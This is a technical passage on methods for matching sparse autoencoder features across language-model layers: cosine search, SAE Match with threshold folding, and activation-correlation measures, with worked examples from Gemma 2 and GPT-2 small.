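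Two different features can have a cosine above this baseline. Dictionaries contain families of related features, such as several for different months, and their decoder columns may be far more similar than random vectors are. The baseline is a lower bound for the cut-off, and the same-layer control with a second seed shows how high the cosines can get when the layer hasn't changed.

When Laptev and colleagues built chains of features for steering, they ended a chain where the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, and kept MLP and attention features with a cosine of at least 0.15. The 0.5 cut-off is probably safe for Gemma 2 2B, but 0.15 is less than twice the value for evenly spread random directions, so some of the features it admits may match by chance.

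### Four readings of a residual stream feature

To classify a residual stream feature by origin, Laptev and colleagues compute the best cosine of its decoder column f with each of three dictionaries, those for the previous residual stream (R), the MLP output (M) and the attention output (A):

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \left( f \cdot W_{dec,\,:,k}^{(P)} \right), \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

The pattern of high and low scores suggests where the feature came from.

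| s for the previous residual stream | s for the MLP or attention output | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: it already existed, and the MLP or attention acted on it |
| Low | High | Newly created by the MLP or attention |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by the best cosine |

The boundary between high and low cosine similarity differs from layer to layer, and the classification depends heavily on it. In the particle physics chain, the layer 17 feature has a cosine of 0.48 with its match in the previous residual stream and 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories. Laptev and colleagues classify it as processed, which seems reasonable. They classify the layer 7 feature the same way, although its residual score is only 0.30, against an MLP score of 0.82. A stricter reader would call that feature newly created. Its residual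 match at layer 6 is about dark matter detection, so the topic alone isn't enough to decide which classification is right.

A high MLP score is also ambiguous, because the MLP might have added information to the feature or only strengthened a direction that was already present. If the MLP partly erased the feature, it would write in the opposite direction and the cosine would be negative. The maximum ignores negative cosines, so the table would list the feature as carried over. Recording the most negative cosine as well would reveal these cases without computing any more cosines.

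When both scores are low, a feature may still be a combination of earlier features. Suppose an attention feature and an MLP feature write at right angles to each other with equal strength, and the downstream SAE learns their sum as one feature. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√2, or 0.71. With three such features the cosine falls to 0.58, and with five to 0.45. Searching for a single best match can't find these combinations. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, describe cases in which two features together make a third fire although neither resembles it. They found that most of the strong causal links in a small model had no close decoder match.

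Because the weights are fixed, the classification also gives every feature a single origin, but on real text the origin varies. Laptev and colleagues sorted active features by which of their three matches were firing on the same token, and the same feature could fall into different groups depending on the token and its context. The label from the weights is therefore best read as the feature's most likely origin.

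### Drift and firing

Decoder matching assumes that a direction means the same thing at both layers. Balcells and colleagues doubted this for GPT-2 small, and even slow drift adds up over many layers. Suppose a feature keeps its meaning but each layer rotates its direction slightly, independently of earlier rotations, so that its directions at adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.95. After ten layers, its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Comparing layers 2 and 12 directly would then miss a feature that is easy to match between adjacent layers.

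For this reason Laptev and colleagues match only neighbouring layers and chain the results. Chaining deals with gradual drift, but after one wrong match the rest of the chain follows a different feature. If each match independently had a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 24 matches would be entirely right only about 29% of the time. Reporting the lowest cosine along a chain as well as the average helps, because the average can hide a single bad match.

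Decoder columns also contain no information about when a feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a decoder column that points in the right direction while TopK almost never selects the matching encoder row, because it usually selects another feature instead. Such a feature looks like an excellent match but contributes almost nothing to the model's reconstructed state. Running the SAE on a small amount of text is enough to find these features so that they can be removed before matching. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly applies a minimum firing rate before using its labelled features to train a classifier.

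Removing rarely active features doesn't help when both features fire regularly but have different thresholds, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the thresholds. The thresholds are stored with the SAE's weights, so a method can take them into account without running text through the model.

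## One-to-one matching with thresholds folded into the weights

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky et al.) introduced SAE Match, which uses the activation thresholds as well as the decoder directions. It pairs all the features of both layers at once, so no two upstream features can have the same downstream partner. Like the cosine search, it needs no text.

In the slides for their ICLR 2025 talk, Balagansky and colleagues give the two assumptions behind the method: most features stay the same as the residual stream passes through a layer, and a feature that does so has the same decoder vector at both layers. If both assumptions held exactly, the downstream dictionary would be the upstream dictionary in a different order, and matching would only have to recover that order.

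### Aligning networks with shuffled units

The method adapts an idea from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which merges two separately trained networks by averaging their weights. A plain average usually performs badly, partly because unit 7 in one network may have the same function as unit 212 in the other. *Git Re-Basin* therefore reorders one network's hidden units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's before averaging. As with SAE features, reordering the units doesn't change what the network computes.

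Git Re-Basin tried matching units by their activations on the training data and by their weights alone. The two approaches performed about equally well, and weight matching was orders of magnitude faster. This result is encouraging for a data-free method, although it comes mostly from image classifiers.

SAEs are easier to align than deep networks. In a deep network, most weight matrices connect two sets of hidden units, so the best order for one set depends on the order chosen for the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders jointly is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so nobody knows an efficient exact method. An SAE has only two weight matrices, with one set of hidden units between them. The residual stream has the same coordinates at both layers, so only the hidden units need reordering, and a standard algorithm finds their best permutation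 exactly.

In other ways, SAEs suit this method less well than the networks in *Git Re-Basin*. Those networks all learned the same kind of task, whereas SAEs at two layers reconstruct different activations. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* notes that earlier studies needed very wide networks for this kind of merging, up to 32 times the normal width for one image model. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that for SAEs trained from different seeds, the average cosine between matched features falls as the dictionary gets wider.

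### From squared distance to a sum of inner products

Let uᵢ be the decoder column of upstream feature i and v_j that of downstream feature j. A permutation π gives each upstream feature i its own downstream partner π(i). SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert u_i - v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives three sums:

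$$\sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_i \lVert v_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 \;-\; 2 \sum_i u_i \cdot v_{\pi(i)}$$

The first sum doesn't depend on π. The second doesn't either, because a permutation uses every downstream feature exactly once and so only changes the order in which the squared lengths are added. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the inner products uᵢ · v_π(i). In matrix form, this is

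$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P} \left\langle P,\; W_{dec}^{(A)\top} W_{dec}^{(B)} \right\rangle_F$$

where P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, P_ij = 1 means that upstream feature i goes with downstream feature j, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The published formula leaves out the square on the distance, but the two problems are only equivalent with it, and the text around the formula does refer to mean squared error.

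When the decoder columns have length 1, the matrix on the right is the same cosine matrix that the top-1 search uses. The two methods differ only in how they choose entries from it.

The equivalence depends on the one-to-one rule. Suppose upstream features may share partners, and an upstream column of length 1 has two candidates. The first points in exactly the same direction but has length 3, and the second has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the upstream column. The first has the larger inner product (3 against 0.8), but the second has the smaller squared distance (0.4 against 4). A best-partner search can therefore give different answers under the two measures when columns have unequal lengths.

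### Solving the assignment

The linear assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and column of a matrix so that the total is as large as possible. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features can be paired in about 10^62,000 ways, but the Hungarian algorithm and related algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all. In the worst case, the computation grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size F, so going from 16K to 65K features multiplies it by 64, and going from 16K to 131K multiplies it by 512.

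Memory is also a constraint, because an exact solver generally needs the whole matrix at once, while the top-k search can process it in chunks. At 64 bits per entry, the matrix takes 2.1 GB for 16K dictionaries, 34 GB for 65K and 137 GB for 131K.

A small example shows how the assignment can differ from the top-1 search. Take these cosines:

| | Downstream feature 1 | Downstream feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
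| Upstream feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Upstream feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The top-1 search matches both upstream features to downstream feature 1. The one-to-one assignment matches upstream feature 1 to downstream feature 2 and upstream feature 2 to downstream feature 1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other pairing. The final matching therefore omits the closest pair in the table, which has a cosine of 0.90.

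Paulo and Belrose saw this happen between SAEs trained with different seeds. When a feature's best cosine was higher than its cosine with its assigned partner, the better partner already belonged to another feature. This doesn't happen often. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their top-1 rule with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). But these comparisons used SAEs from the same layer. Between layers, splits and mergers probably make several features compete for the same partner more often.

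The solver also returns no measure of confidence for each pair. Ghosh and colleagues' proof that encoder and decoder assignments eventually agree assumes that the best permutation beats every other by a fixed margin. But in a real dictionary, swapping the partners of two poorly matched features may barely change the total, making the solver's choice between the two pairings nearly arbitrary.

### Folding the thresholds

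Parameter folding rescales each JumpReLU feature by its own threshold. For a feature with encoder row wᵢ, encoder bias bᵢ, decoder column dᵢ and threshold θᵢ, the new values are:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

The decoder bias stays as it is. To see that the SAE's output doesn't change, follow one feature through both steps:

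1. The old pre-activation was pᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. The new one is pᵢ/θᵢ.
2. The new pre-activation exceeds 1 exactly when pᵢ exceeds θᵢ, so the feature fires on the same tokens as before.
3. When it fires, its activation is pᵢ/θᵢ, and the decoder multiplies this by θᵢdᵢ. The thresholds cancel, leaving pᵢdᵢ, the same contribution as before.

For example, a feature with a threshold of 5 and a pre-activation of 8 adds a vector of length 8 to the reconstruction before folding. After folding, its threshold is 1, its pre-activation is 1.6, and its decoder column has length 5, so it still adds a vector of length 1.6 × 5 = 8.

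The published formula multiplies the encoder matrix by the diagonal matrix of 1/θ on the right, which is correct only if the encoder is stored with one column per feature. If each feature is a row, as in the equations here, the diagonal matrix goes on the left. A threshold near zero also produces a very large encoder row. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which uses nearly the same rescaling to give all features a common activation function, sets a floor on the thresholds at a tenth of their median so that dead features, which never fire, don't inflate the scale of the encoder. The same floor makes sense for matching whenever the score includes encoder rows. The few features it affects end up with a rescaled threshold below 1.

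Balagansky and colleagues introduced folding because the vectors in Gemma 2's residual stream change in length with depth, and the average threshold follows the same trend. Decoder columns of length 1 don't reflect this change. Folding restores the scale to the columns, so the distance between two columns reflects the size of the states they help reconstruct.

### What folding does to the assignment

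Before folding, each pair of features contributes its cosine to the total. After folding, the upstream column has length θᵢ and the downstream column has length φ_j, where φ_j is the downstream threshold. The objective becomes:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \theta_i\, \phi_{\pi(i)}\, \cos\left( u_i, v_{\pi(i)} \right)$$

A pair in which both thresholds are 10 now counts a hundred times as much as a pair in which both are 1, so features with high thresholds dominate the assignment. This can change who is paired with whom. Suppose upstream features a and b have thresholds 10 and 1, and so do downstream features c and d:

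| Pairing | Cosines | Total without folding | Total with folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with d, b with c | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| a with c, b with d | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 50 + 0.2 = 50.2 |

Without folding, the solver chooses two close pairs. With folding, it chooses two poor ones, because a and c both have high thresholds. More generally, if all the cosines were equal, the largest total would come from pairing features in order of threshold, highest with highest. Folding therefore pulls features towards partners of similar threshold rank. This helps if a feature's threshold is stable across layers, but hurts if thresholds differ because of SAE training.

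Folding can change the decoder matching only through differences between the thresholds within a layer. If every downstream threshold is 20% higher, every score rises by 20% and the best permutation stays the same, so growth in the length of the residual stream can't be what changes the matching. Balagansky and colleagues explain folding by the growth of the hidden state, which is therefore at best an incomplete explanation for decoder columns. In later measurements, folding barely changed the permutation.

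Folding doesn't affect the cosine of any single pair either, since multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its direction alone. A top-1 cosine search gives the same matches before and after. The squared distance does change, and becomes harder to interpret:

$$\lVert \theta_i u_i - \phi_j v_j \rVert^2 = \theta_i^2 + \phi_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i \phi_j \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

If both thresholds are 10, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a squared distance of 20, while a pair with a cosine of 0.5 and both thresholds at 1 has a squared distance of 1. Ranking matches by folded error puts the worse pair first, so it's worth recording the cosine of each match as well.

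SAE Match normally includes the encoder rows and biases in the distance, along with the decoder columns. With unit decoder columns, the folded score of a pair is then

$$\theta_i \phi_j \,(u_i \cdot v_j) \;+\; \frac{w_i \cdot w_j + b_i b_j}{\theta_i \phi_j}$$

where w_j and b_j belong to the downstream feature. Folding multiplies the decoder part by the product of the thresholds and divides the encoder part by it. If both thresholds are 5, the decoder part becomes 25 times larger and the encoder part 25 times smaller, so their ratio changes by a factor of 625. Balagansky and colleagues report that folding raised the decoder error and lowered the encoder error, which suggests that the Gemma thresholds are mostly above 1. In that case, the full folded method is close to matching on decoder columns alone.

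Their comparison at layers 19 and 20 fits this. Matching on the decoder alone did about as well as matching on the encoder and decoder together, measured by how often matched features fire together, while matching on the encoder alone did poorly. Encoder rows are noisier because they depend on a feature's neighbours. Folding may make this worse because it shrinks the encoder rows of high-threshold features and so gives low-threshold features the most weight.

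### Dictionaries without a threshold per feature

TopK SAEs have no thresholds to fold. BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, usually switch to a single threshold for all features after training. As Laptev and colleagues note, Llama Scope's dictionaries began as TopK SAEs, and they also use a single threshold. Folding a single threshold multiplies all the decoder scores by the same number, so it doesn't change an assignment based only on the decoder. If the score also includes the encoder, folding changes the balance between the encoder and decoder parts, but this change doesn't reflect differences between features.

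Another option for the scale is each feature's average activation on the tokens where it fires. This needs some text, though far less than a full activation-based match. The rescaled weights should be used only to compute the matches. Running a TopK SAE with them would change which k features have the largest pre-activations, and so its output. JumpReLU doesn't have this problem because each feature is compared only with its own threshold.

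Thresholds also depend on how the SAE was trained. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) plots thresholds against L0 for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. The JumpReLU thresholds were far lower and rose with L0. A threshold therefore partly reflects the sparsity setting as well as the size of the activations, and folding in thresholds from two SAEs with very different L0 values may add a training difference to the matching score.

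### Folded and unfolded matches in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, mainly with Gemma Scope's 16K residual stream SAEs. They computed a permutation for every pair of adjacent layers, once with folding and once without. For tests that needed text, they sampled 100 passages each from web pages, code and Wikipedia, cut them to 1,024 tokens and left out the start-of-text token.

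In the first comparison, folded matching gave a lower error between matched weights than unfolded matching. But the error was computed on folded weights even for the permutations found without folding. Folded matching minimises the total of this error, so with an exact solver, no other permutation can have a lower total. The result confirms that the two methods choose different pairs, but it isn't evidence that the folded pairs are better.

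Comparing feature descriptions is more informative, because neither method optimises for it. Balagansky and colleagues took descriptions written by GPT-4o from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. They followed 100 features through 16 layers, about 1,600 comparisons in all, and asked a language model to label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". They started with GPT-4o as the judge and switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini when the results hardly changed. The prompt included worked examples, such as a feature for data labelling and one for types of label in a structured format, which count as the same, and a feature for universities and one for the term "pi", which count as different.

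Folded matches received more favourable labels than unfolded ones, including in the deeper layers. But with about 100 pairs per layer, a share near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so small differences at a single layer could be noise. The judge also works only from descriptions of the features, so if both are wrong or both are vague, its label is weak evidence of whether the features match.

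The judge labelled almost no pairs "same" before layer 10, which the uneven L0 values may partly explain. Balagansky and colleagues also measured a matching score, which they define as the probability that paired features activate at the two layers. The score followed a similar pattern but didn't fall to zero in the early layers. With an L0 of 70 and 16,384 features, an average feature fires on about 0.4% of tokens, so even a modest score is well above what random pairs would give. The early matches may therefore contain some information that the descriptions miss, especially if early features have several meanings.

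They also checked whether feature pairs with smaller weight errors were closer in meaning. From layer 19 to layer 20, the pairs with the smallest decoder error had similar descriptions, while the features in the pairs with the largest error had no real counterpart. For three pairs of layers, "same" pairs tended to have lower errors than the others. The range of errors differed between layer pairs, so a cut-off chosen for one can't be reused for another.

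### Replacing a layer with a permutation

If most features pass through a layer unchanged, it should be possible to skip the layer and predict its output from the matches, as Balagansky and colleagues did in their sparsity experiment. In symbols, the prediction from layer t to layer t + 1 is:

$$z^{(t)} = \sigma\left( W_{enc}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{enc}^{(t)} \right), \qquad \hat{z}^{(t+1)} = P^{\top} z^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W_{dec}^{(t+1)} \hat{z}^{(t+1)} + b_{dec}^{(t+1)}$$

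The published equation multiplies the activations by P, but given how the assignment defines P, it should multiply them by Pᵀ. Suppose upstream features 1, 2 and 3 match downstream features 2, 3 and 1. Downstream position 1 should then receive the activation of upstream feature 3. Multiplying by Pᵀ does this, but multiplying by P gives it the activation of upstream feature 2. The mistake produces no error message because the output is still a valid list of activations.

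Balagansky and colleagues judged the prediction by the increase in the model's next-word loss and by explained variance. Their printed formula for explained variance is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true state. That ratio is the share of the variance that the prediction fails to explain, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Since they treat higher values as better throughout, their plots presumably show the usual quantity:

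$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left( \hat{h}^{(t+1)} - h^{(t+1)} \right)}{\mathrm{Var}\left( h^{(t+1)} \right)}$$

If the error has a fifth of the variance of the true state, this gives 0.8, while the printed formula gives 0.2. Variance also ignores constant offsets, so a prediction that is wrong by the same vector on every token gets a perfect 1. The loss is therefore a useful second check.

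From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way did little damage to the model. The damage was smallest on web text, and performance dropped at the last layer on code. Balagansky and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. One of their baselines encoded and decoded the state at layer t with its own SAE and used that reconstruction as the state at layer t + 1, without matching. In the lower layers of Gemma, matching explained less variance than this baseline, and in later layers it explained about as much. In the separate sparsity experiment at layers 20 and 21, matching raised the loss more than the baseline did.

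The baseline predicts Σ zᵢuᵢ plus the upstream decoder bias, while matching predicts Σ zᵢv_π(i) plus the downstream decoder bias. If every match were perfect, uᵢ and v_π(i) would be identical and the predictions would differ only in their biases. Bad matches therefore make the prediction worse, but good ones can hardly improve on the baseline. This makes the test good at detecting wrong matches among features that fire often and strongly. It is much less informative about rare features, and swapping two features with similar directions barely changes the prediction. Consistent with this, Balagansky and colleagues found higher explained variance when they applied the permutation only to pairs with a low error.

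Folding can matter here even when it leaves the permutation alone. If both the encoding and the decoding use folded weights, feature i contributes

$$z_i\, \frac{\phi_{\pi(i)}}{\theta_i}\, v_{\pi(i)}$$

An activation of 8 with an upstream threshold of 4 and a downstream threshold of 5 becomes 8 × 5/4 = 10. If thresholds grow with the residual stream, this scales the prediction to the size of the next layer's activations, which a prediction without folding would not do. Growth in the residual stream affects the predicted activations, though not which features are matched.

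### Chaining permutations across several layers

Combining a permutation from layer A to layer B with one from B to C gives an approximate match from A to C. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and so 325 pairs of layers, but chaining needs only the 25 assignments between neighbours, and following a chain takes only index lookups. When permutations are stored as matrices, the order of multiplication depends on the same convention as before. Balagansky and colleagues write the A-to-B matrix on the right, which is correct for matrices that act on activations, but it goes on the left for matrices defined by the assignment.

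They compared chained permutations with direct assignments from layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer. The language model judge again compared descriptions, and they averaged its labels, counting "different" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "same" as 3. Similarity declined gradually with distance but remained significant for about five layers. Chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but worse than direct ones over longer distances. An average of 2 could mean that every pair was a "maybe" or that half were "same" and half "different".

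A wrong link in a one-to-one chain always affects at least two features. If feature a is matched to feature b's correct partner, b must be matched to a different feature, and both chains follow the wrong feature from that layer on. In a top-1 search, one feature's match never blocks another's, so errors don't spread this way, although two chains can merge and stay merged.

Cao and colleagues argue that matching by decoder vectors works well only between consecutive layers. Each SAE learns its decoder vectors by reconstructing its own layer's activations, and those activations become less alike as layers get farther apart. The direct assignments in Gemma's later layers held up better than this suggests, but their decline over about five layers is consistent with the argument.

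## Matching by activations on shared text

Researchers can also match features by running text through the model and comparing when the features fire. An SAE's activations already reflect its biases and its thresholds or TopK selection, so this approach needs no parameter folding. The two SAEs can also differ in dictionary width or input dimension, because the comparison uses only each feature's activation on each token. However, this approach takes more computation, and the matches depend on the text.

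### Running totals instead of stored activations

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a batch of tokens through the model and take the residual stream at both layers.
2. Encode each layer's vectors with that layer's SAE.
3. Add the batch's counts and sums to running totals.
4. After the last batch, compute a score for every pair of features from the totals.

Balcells and colleagues used batches of 32 passages with 128 tokens each. They kept running totals instead of storing every activation, because 10 million tokens produce about 3 trillion activations across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which would take up about 12 terabytes at 32 bits each.

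Let x_t be the activation of upstream feature i on token t, and y_t the activation of downstream feature j. Computing their Pearson correlation requires Σx, Σx², Σy, Σy² and Σxy. Σxy has one entry for every pair of features, while the other sums have one per feature. For two dictionaries of 24,576 features, Σxy has 604 million entries and takes 2.4 GB.

Computing Σxy by ordinary matrix multiplication takes 604 million multiplications per token. Over 10 million tokens, that is about 13,000 times the work of computing the decoder cosine matrix for the same dictionaries. Almost all of these multiplications involve a zero, though. If 70 features are active at each layer, only 70 × 70 = 4,900 products per token are nonzero, and computing only those takes less computation than encoding the tokens. The nonzero activations are also small enough to store. At 8 bytes per active feature, 10 million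 tokens take about 5.6 GB per layer, and a researcher can then try a new measure without running the model again.

The two activations in each product must belong to the same piece of text. This is automatic within one model, because every layer has one vector per token, but it is harder between models that tokenize text differently. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared only models with the same tokenizer. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, cut the text into windows that contain the same string in every model.

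Even within one model, comparing activations token by token misses some relations, because attention can copy information from one token to a later one. If an upstream feature fires on "Dallas" and the downstream feature that depends on it fires three tokens later, the two never fire together, so their score is close to zero.

### Pearson correlation

With N tokens in total, the correlation between the two features is:

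$$r_{ij} = \frac{N\sum_t x_t y_t - \sum_t x_t \sum_t y_t}{\sqrt{N\sum_t x_t^2 - \left(\sum_t x_t\right)^2}\;\sqrt{N\sum_t y_t^2 - \left(\sum_t y_t\right)^2}}$$

The value of r is close to 1 when the two activations rise and fall in proportion. If every downstream activation became 2.5 times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would both become 2.5 times larger, and r would stay the same. It therefore needs no correction for the growth of the residual stream with depth or for rescaling of an SAE's features.

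Most features are zero on nearly every token, which makes the products of the means very small. For such features the formula is roughly

$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 \, \sum_t y_t^2}}$$

Because the activations are squared, strong ones count far more than weak ones. The table shows an upstream feature that fires on four tokens out of several million, along with two possible downstream partners.

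| Token | Upstream feature | Downstream feature with a higher threshold | Downstream feature with a different order of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Correlation with the upstream feature | | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The partner with the higher threshold misses half of the tokens, but its correlation is still 0.96 because it misses only those with weak activations. The other partner fires on exactly the right tokens, but its correlation is only 0.51.

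### The best partner and its direction

Matching usually keeps only the highest correlation for each feature. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, call this the max pairwise Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_i^{A \to B} = \max_j \, r_{ij}$$

The score is not symmetric, because a feature's best partner may have a better partner of its own. Suppose upstream feature a correlates most strongly with downstream feature d, at 0.6, while d correlates most strongly with upstream feature b, at 0.9. The forward score of a is then 0.6, but the backward score of d is 0.9. Averages over a whole dictionary can also depend on the direction. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a similarly sized Mamba model, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, and found higher scores from Mamba to Pythia than from Pythia to Mamba. They attribute this to Mamba having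 a larger share of simple features, which tend to correlate more strongly.

Several features may share a partner, so the average best-partner score is always at least as high as the average under a one-to-one assignment. Ognev and colleagues therefore use it as an upper bound on how well any one-to-one assignment could match separately trained SAEs.

*Towards Universality* provides reference points for interpreting scores between layers. Wang and colleagues ran 1 million tokens of web text through the models and searched all layers for each Pythia feature's best match. The average score was 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. Average scores can therefore be well below 1 even when both SAEs read identical activations.

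Scores also depended on the kind of feature. Features with a score near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, since two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Most features scoring below 0.2 had no clear meaning. Scores fell in later layers, where features are more complex. A fixed cut-off will therefore discard more features in later layers, even if those layers carry them forward equally well.

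Wang and colleagues corrected for complexity by subtracting each feature's score against a Pythia model trained with a different seed. Training a second SAE on the same layer with a different seed allows the same correction when matching between layers. If a feature scores 0.60 against the next layer and 0.62 against the second SAE at its own layer, it has probably passed through almost unchanged, even though 0.60 looks low by itself.

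An assignment solver can also match features using the correlation matrix. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does this to track features between checkpoints of the same model during training. It accepts a pair only if the correlation is at least 0.5, so some features remain unmatched, and it excludes features that fire on fewer than 0.5% of the samples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses the best permutation to calculate a single correlation between the sparse features of two models, which measures how well the dictionaries match overall but not how well any one pair matches.

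### Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity

Other measures ignore how strongly a feature fires and count only whether it fires. Let n_i be the number of tokens on which the upstream feature fires, n_j the number for the downstream feature, and n_ij the number on which both do. Then:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}$$

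Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is, so it is high only when the features fire on nearly the same tokens. Sufficiency is how often the downstream feature fires when the upstream one does, and it can be high even if the downstream feature also fires on many other tokens. Necessity is how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does, and it can be high even if the upstream feature also fires on many other tokens.

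Suppose the upstream feature fires on 1,000 tokens and the downstream feature fires on 200 of them and nowhere else. Necessity is 1, but sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.2. If each feature fires at a constant strength, their Pearson correlation is about 0.45. A researcher looking only at Pearson or Jaccard would probably reject this pair, but the high necessity shows that the downstream feature fires on a subset of the upstream feature's tokens. Balcells and colleagues also use sufficiency and necessity to look for features that combine like logic gates.

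Jaccard similarity follows from the other two scores:

$$\frac{1}{\text{Jaccard}} = \frac{1}{\text{sufficiency}} + \frac{1}{\text{necessity}} - 1$$

It therefore can't exceed the lower of them. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), which groups the features of a single SAE by how often they fire together, includes other such measures. One, the overlap coefficient, divides n_ij by the smaller of n_i and n_j, so it equals the larger of sufficiency and necessity. It is 1 in the example above but doesn't show which feature is more general.

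If a feature never fires in the sample, sufficiency or necessity is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same formula as sufficiency for pairs of features within one SAE, and adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid this.

The chance level of these scores depends on how often the features fire. If two features are unrelated, their sufficiency is the downstream feature's firing rate. This rate is close to zero for most features, but some fire almost all the time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model in which 10% of features fired on more than 90% of inputs, although the typical share was 0.02% to 0.04%. A downstream feature like this has a sufficiency of about 0.9 or more with nearly every upstream feature. Pearson correlation avoids the problem by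 subtracting the means. Dividing sufficiency by the downstream firing rate shows how much more often the downstream feature fires than it would by chance.

### All pairs in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues computed all four measures for every pair of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens from the Pile. Each layer's SAE has 24,576 features, so the 11 layer pairs contain more than 6 billion feature pairs. For Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity, they counted a feature as active on a token if its activation was at least 20% of its maximum.

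Storing four scores per feature pair took about 100 GB. Scores below 0.1 were set to zero, since most scores were close to zero and weren't used later. Storing only Σxy and n_ij for each layer pair, along with the totals for each feature, takes about half as much space and still lets a researcher compute all four measures. Keeping only each feature's five best partners in both directions takes about 2 MB per measure and layer pair, but a researcher can't then change the cut-off and find every pair above it.

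Scores from different measures aren't directly comparable, so a cut-off chosen for one, such as the Pearson cut-off of 0.95 used by Balcells and colleagues, shouldn't be reused for another. Suppose two features fire equally often and share two-thirds of their firings. Sufficiency and necessity are then 0.67, and the Pearson correlation is also about 0.67 if the activation strengths are constant, but Jaccard similarity is only 0.5. Among the sample pairs that Balcells and colleagues list, one with a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 has nearly identical descriptions, both about seriousness and urgency. In another pair, with a Pearson correlation of 0.60, one description is about sensitive or controversial issues and the other is about "MDA and ADA-related entities". These are single examples with unreliable labels.

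### How much text is enough

A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 100 times in 10 million tokens and 20 times in 2 million. If its downstream partner really fires on half of the tokens where the feature does, measured sufficiency falls between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of samples with 100 firings. With 20 firings the range is about 0.28 to 0.72, which is too wide to separate a good partner from a mediocre one.

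Balcells and colleagues tested how the amount of text affected the number of feature pairs with enough data. They treated a pair as never firing together if it did so 10 times or fewer, because a score based on so few cases may be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were in this group with 2 million tokens and 86% were with 10 million, so the extra text moved about 60 million pairs out of it. Most pairs should be in this group however much text is available, since most features are unrelated.

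They then compared the Pearson scores from 10 million tokens with those from 100 million. The average absolute difference was 0.00019, and the sets of pairs without a score overlapped by 97.7%. They concluded that 10 million tokens were enough. The comparison is good evidence for the matrix as a whole but weaker evidence for the matches, which make up a tiny part of it. If the best-partner scores of all 24,576 upstream features each changed by 0.1, the average over 604 million pairs would change by only 0.000004. Comparing just the best partners, separately for common and rare features, would be a more informative test.

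Taking the maximum makes the problem of rare features worse. If a feature fires on only one token in the sample, its correlation is exactly 1 with every feature that also fires only on that token. Lan and colleagues used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens to pair features between models. In 22,500 tokens, a feature that fires on one in 100,000 tokens has about a 20% chance of firing at all. They reported that their results didn't change drastically with more tokens, but those results measure the similarity of whole sets of features, so they are weak evidence that individual pairs are right.

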